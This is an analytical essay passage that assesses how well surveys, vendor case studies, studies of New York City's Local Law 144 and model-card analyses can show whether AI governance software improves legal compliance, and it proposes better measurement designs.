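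When engineers don't want what the law requires, the team probably needs a deadline, or a person or form that can hold up the release, like the privacy form Deng and colleagues described. Paul and Nandy's software can also block a release, but only if managers don't switch off the check or lower the threshold when a deadline is close.

Work that produces only a document isn't necessarily symbolic. If the start-up's chatbot already made clear that it was an AI, the software didn't need to change, and a lawyer now has a record to examine. The same record would be symbolic if users had missed the icon and ignored the message, and the company hadn't tested whether they would.

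A change to the software does not prove that a company complies better. The logging system helps engineers find errors, but under the Act, logs should also help identify risks to people. Somebody would have to search the logs for those risks, including ones that no customer complains about.

### What a single case can establish

A single case can show that something is possible and how it happened. The start-up's experience disproves the claim that developers always see AI regulation as useless paperwork. It also reveals details that a survey would probably miss, such as the customer deadline that almost ended the logging work.

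A case study of one start-up can't show how often such changes happen. The start-up already held two international certificates, for information security and AI management, and employed a governance officer, which many companies of its size don't. Its managers had also chosen to prepare for rules that didn't yet apply to their products. A team with a legal deadline might take the documentation more seriously or rush it.

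From one case, we also can't separate the effect of the workshop from everything else that happened that winter. A company with 20 development teams could hold the workshop for ten of them, chosen at random, and for the other ten six months later. Before the second round, an engineer and a lawyer who didn't know which teams had attended could inspect all 20 products and their documents. Their findings would show whether the first ten teams had changed their software more than the others or had only written more about it.

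## Surveys and public records: whether organisations comply better

Surveys can cover hundreds of companies, and at least one links governance software to better results. But respondents are describing their own employers. To find out what companies actually do, researchers need records that an outsider can check. New York City created such records when it required employers to publish bias audits of their hiring software.

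### What governance staff report about their employers

The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Fuelle and Sentinella, 2025) draws on a survey that the privacy association IAPP ran in spring 2024. More than 670 people in 45 countries and territories responded, and 77% said their organisation was currently working on AI governance. The IAPP also asked whether the AI governance budget was adequate and whether respondents were confident in their compliance with the EU AI Act. They answered before anyone had to comply with the Act, which entered into force in August 2024.

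Sentinella works for the IAPP and Fuelle for Credo AI, a company that sells AI governance software. They write that AI governance "has proved its value to organizations", but high activity or confidence doesn't prove this. They also acknowledge that their data don't show whether organisations started with AI or with AI governance. Sixty-one per cent of respondents said a lack of tangible metrics made it hard to report on AI governance, so many of the people who judge these programmes have little to measure them by.

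The IAPP's next survey, for its *Organizational Digital Governance Report*, went to its members between April and June 2025. It had 74 questions and more than 600 respondents. A company where nobody is responsible for privacy or AI is unlikely to employ an IAPP member, so the survey probably makes governance look more common than it is. The IAPP's *AI Governance Vendor Report*, published in January 2026, classifies products mainly from public information and doesn't measure their effects.

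Results from different surveys are hard to compare because the questions differ. Compliance Week's *AI & Compliance Survey 2026* (2026), produced with the software company konaAI, covered 193 leaders in compliance, ethics, risk and audit. About 25% had implemented a strong governance framework. The IAPP's earlier figure of 77% measured work on governance, which a company can do for years without having a strong framework, so the two figures don't show a decline.

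Some surveys also compare one opinion with another. Schellman, a firm that carries out compliance audits, surveyed 525 professionals in the United States. In *74% of Enterprises Say They Are Audit-Ready for AI*, O'Bannon (2026) reports that 74% believed they could pass an AI compliance audit today, while 27% described their governance programmes as fully mature. According to the article's headline, only 27% are really ready for an audit. But nobody audited these companies, and a company whose programme is not fully mature might still pass.

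The privacy software company Transcend (2026) surveyed people at its own booth at an IAPP event and concluded that privacy teams want the right tools. People who stop at a software vendor's booth are probably more interested in software than most people on privacy teams. A larger sample wouldn't solve these problems. ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) has far more respondents than the others, but its 90% figure is the share who believe employees use AI, not a measure of actual use.

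### Why buyers of a tool may already govern well

The most direct claim about governance software comes from Gartner, a research and advisory company. *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (Gartner, 2026) reports that, among 360 organisations surveyed in the second quarter of 2025, those that had deployed an AI governance platform were 3.4 times more likely to achieve high effectiveness in AI governance. Gartner (2025) describes what appears to be the same survey, whose respondents worked for organisations with at least 250 full-time employees in North America, Europe and Asia/Pacific, in every industry except IT software.

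Gartner ran the survey. It also advises companies that want to invest in these platforms and rates the vendors in its *Magic Quadrant for AI Governance Platforms*. This interest doesn't make the figure wrong. But the survey could have found a similar result even if the platforms had no effect and every respondent judged their organisation accurately.

Suppose that 120 of 360 organisations already have experienced staff and clear rules, and the other 240 don't. Of the well-run organisations, 80% are highly effective at AI governance, compared with 10% of the rest. The well-run ones are also much more likely to buy a platform:

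| | Organisations | Highly effective | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well run, with platform | 90 | 72 | 80% |
| Well run, without platform | 30 | 24 | 80% |
| Others, with platform | 30 | 3 | 10% |
| Others, without platform | 210 | 21 | 10% |
| All with platform | 120 | 75 | 62.5% |
| All without platform | 240 | 45 | 18.75% |

The platform makes no difference to either kind of organisation. Organisations with one are 3.3 times as likely to be highly effective because most of them were well run before they bought it.

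Something like this may well happen in practice. Fuelle and Sentinella found that mature governance programmes were more common in organisations with higher revenue, sufficient budgets and greater exposure to regulation, and these organisations can also most easily afford software. Conversely, some companies may buy a platform only after a scandal, which would make platforms look less useful than they are. Part of Gartner's 3.4 may be a real effect, since a platform could help a company find systems that nobody had registered, but the survey can't show how large that part is.

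News coverage can present such correlations as effects. IDM's *Gartner*, a trade publication article, reports that investment in outside governance products "increases the likelihood of high value by 1.9 times". The "value" is business value from generative AI, not compliance, and a company could get a lot of it from a chatbot that breaks the law. The correlation could also arise because a company whose AI products succeed has more systems to govern and more money to spend on governing them.

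### Case studies from the makers

The UK government and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publish online catalogues of AI governance tools with case studies that the makers submit. *Enzai*, a case study by the company of that name, describes its AI Governance Hub. The hub's dashboard collects the results of a customer's assessments and labels each AI system as fully compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. Enzai lists greater visibility, accountability and robustness among the benefits, and claims that the hub provides "assurance that no issues will be missed".

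Enzai's case study describes what the hub is supposed to do. It doesn't name a customer or report any measurements, such as how many systems a customer had registered before and after it installed the hub, or how long problems stayed open. Under limitations, Enzai concedes that the hub alone can't ensure that an organisation meets its legal duties, and recommends three more of its own products.

The OECD's *Advai* (2024) describes Advai Insight, a platform that translates robustness measurements for managers without a technical background. It lists better-informed decisions and easier compliance among the benefits, again without figures. But Advai is more open about the limits, accepting that the platform may not fully replace technical expertise and that experts may still have to explain details the dashboard can't convey. The customer also has to connect new models and disconnect old ones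 to keep the dashboard accurate.

These concessions are useful because a vendor has little reason to invent them. They also undermine the idea that a dashboard lets a compliance officer work without an engineer. The catalogues are a good place to find out what a tool does, but publication on a government website isn't evidence that the tool works.

### How many employers published their audits

New York City's Local Law 144 regulates software that employers use to choose job applicants or decide on promotions. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* sets out the main conditions: the software must have had a bias audit within the past year, the employer must publish information about the audit, and candidates must receive certain notices. The city has enforced the law since July 2023, and penalties can reach $1,500 per violation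 per day.

Local Law 144 requires an independent auditor to calculate the selection-rate ratios used in the four-fifths rule, but it sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose software selects women at half the rate of men can comply by publishing that result, though the employer may then face a claim under other discrimination laws.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for these documents in late 2023 as a job seeker might. They spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, most of which had hired Cornell graduates. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13, and only 11 had published both. Of the 391 employers, 267 were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, and 14 of these had posted an audit.

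Wright and colleagues don't conclude that the other employers broke the law. The law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. An employer that gives a candidate's score more weight than anything else therefore needs an audit, while one that uses the same software but gives the score and the interview equal weight doesn't. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its use, and job seekers have no way to check.

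Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance" and list seven possible explanations for an employer's silence. They have different legal consequences:

| Explanation | Is the employer in breach? |
|---|---|
| It doesn't use such software | No |
| It uses the software but doesn't know about the law | Yes, if the law covers its use |
| It has decided that the law doesn't cover its use | Only if the decision is wrong |
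| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it uses the software in the meantime |
| It had an audit but is hiding the results | Yes, if it uses the software |
| It sends candidates the notice by email or post | Not of the notice duty |
| It published the documents where few people would find them | Possibly, because the audit summary must be clear and conspicuous |

The researchers also had Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, email the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Some may have been right. One company used hiring software elsewhere but had stopped using it for New York City jobs to comply with the law. In a count of published audits, it would look the same as a company that ignored the law.

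Law360 reported that the study found that most employers had "opted out of complying", which is a stronger claim than the researchers make. A lawyer quoted in the same article was closer to their point, saying that an employer can in effect opt out "by deciding that the law doesn't apply to you".

### Which results employers publish

The audits that employers publish may not be typical. Of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Most hiring software may treat men and women, and different ethnic groups, fairly equally. But in a related study, auditors said in interviews that many tools, possibly most, would fail the rule. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

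An employer with a bad result has a reason to hide it, because a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more than the maximum penalty for one continuing violation, which is $547,500 a year. At least one employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though that employer may have stopped using the software.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for longer and had found 44 reports, covering 116 audits, by November 2024. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, while an industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Companies for which they found no audit did not necessarily break the law, because it doesn't cover software that only stores applications.

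Missing data make the published ratios less reliable. Suppose software selects 500 of 1,000 men and 420 of 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.84. If it also rejected 100 women who did not state their sex, the true ratio would be 0.76. Gerchick and colleagues show that many of the audited tools could fail the four-fifths rule once missing data are taken into account.

Their search also took hundreds of hours, because the city has no central collection of audits and employers post them in different parts of their websites. Some employers replaced last year's audit with the new one at the same web address, so nobody could check whether the ratios had improved unless someone had saved the old version.

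### What the city checked

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law in its first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller found enforcement "ineffective". The city's consumer department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

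The figure of 17 counts violations rather than companies, so it doesn't mean that more than half of the companies had a problem. Timko and Schmidt, whose company offers bias audits, write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that some of the violations involved doubts about auditors' independence, data and methods. They add that the 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had already published an audit. Neither review therefore examined the far more numerous employers that had published nothing.

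The department relied mainly on complaints to find other violations. Vilda Vera Mayuga, who led the department at the time, told the city council that it hadn't received a significant number of them (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). Mayuga also said that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination, and that the administration that passed the law had given it no new resources to fill the gap.

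A low number of complaints is poor evidence of compliance. Applicants often don't know that software rejected them, and those who suspect it may not reach the right office. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's telephone hotline, 75% of their calls about hiring software never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. The department nevertheless replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to investigate why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints.

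The department has since grown and has a new commissioner. In *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (2026), he described a budget of about $78.5 million and listed cases against delivery apps, restaurants and a car dealer, but none under Local Law 144. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) warns employers that quiet enforcement does not mean they are safe. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (November 2026), WilmerHale expects more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. A separate measure, the New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report*, orders research on how such tools affect employees.

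None of this evidence distinguishes employers that use governance software from those that don't. Such software could still help resolve the uncertainty that Wright and colleagues describe. If an employer decides that the law doesn't cover its hiring software, the governance tool could record who made the decision, when, and how much weight recruiters give to the score. A regulator could then compare the record with what recruiters do. But the tool would have to collect these details even when the employer answers "does not apply", and many tools show no further questions after that answer.

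### How completely developers fill in model cards

Model cards are easier to count than bias audits because developers publish them in one place. *What's Documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Developers filled in the training section most consistently. They were least likely to fill in the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation, although a lawyer approving a model would probably start with the last two.

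The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none. Weekly downloads then tended to rise. This suggests that documentation can attract users, but it doesn't show whether those users took more notice of a model's limits.

Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, tested whether an interface could improve model cards. They built DocML, an add-on for the program in which data scientists write and run their code. It prompts them to complete a model card as they work, especially the sections on ethics. In a laboratory study, they found that it improved the quality of documentation. This is encouraging for tool designers, but in daily work people might enter careless answers just to dismiss repeated prompts.

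Completeness is also a weak measure of compliance. Most developers on Hugging Face have no legal duty to fill in every section of a model card. A short card can be accurate, and a full evaluation section can describe an old version of the model. Judging quality requires comparing a sample of cards with the test files.

### Data that would show an effect

To find out whether a governance tool improves compliance, researchers would need to measure the same companies before and after they adopt it, and compare them with similar companies that don't. Suppose inspectors examine hiring software at 20 companies and find that 50% of the systems comply with the law. A year after the companies install a governance tool, the figure is 70%. At 20 similar companies without the tool, it rises from 50% to 62% over the same year. The estimated effect is then:

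(70 − 50) − (62 − 50) = 8 percentage points

The vendor could truthfully advertise an improvement of 20 points, but 12 of those points probably came from something else, such as a stricter regulator. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that both groups would have improved by the same amount without the tool. Researchers can partly check this assumption by comparing the groups over several earlier years.

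This assumption fails if companies buy the tool at the same time as they hire a new head of compliance. A large corporation could avoid the problem by choosing at random which of its subsidiaries get the tool first.

Compliance measurements must not come from the tool itself. A company that starts using a governance dashboard will have more records, so it may look more compliant even if its conduct hasn't changed. It may also look less compliant, because it discovers systems that nobody had registered. Inspectors should therefore use purchasing records and interviews to list the systems at companies with and without the tool, and examine the same kinds of evidence at each company without knowing which ones have it. They should also check decisions to treat a system as outside the law's scope, because a company could otherwise improve its figures by declaring more systems exempt.

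None of the surveys, catalogue entries or studies of Local Law 144 has the data to show whether governance tools improve compliance. Gartner's survey compares companies at one point in time, and the tool makers' case studies have no comparison group. Wright and colleagues write that their evidence can't even show whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination.

Some of the measurements would be fairly cheap. Researchers can already check compliance with the AI Act's chatbot rule by opening a company's chatbot and recording whether it tells them they are talking to an AI. They could also ask a company to delete test accounts under the GDPR, although they would need its cooperation to check the backups. For hiring software, a regulator could inspect a random sample of employers, including those that have published nothing.

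The duties for high-risk systems are harder to check from outside, but they don't take effect until December 2027, so researchers can first record how companies already test, document and oversee these systems. They could do the same in Connecticut, where a new duty to tell applicants about automated hiring tools starts in October 2027. If researchers wait until companies have both the duties and the software, they will have no earlier figures for comparison.
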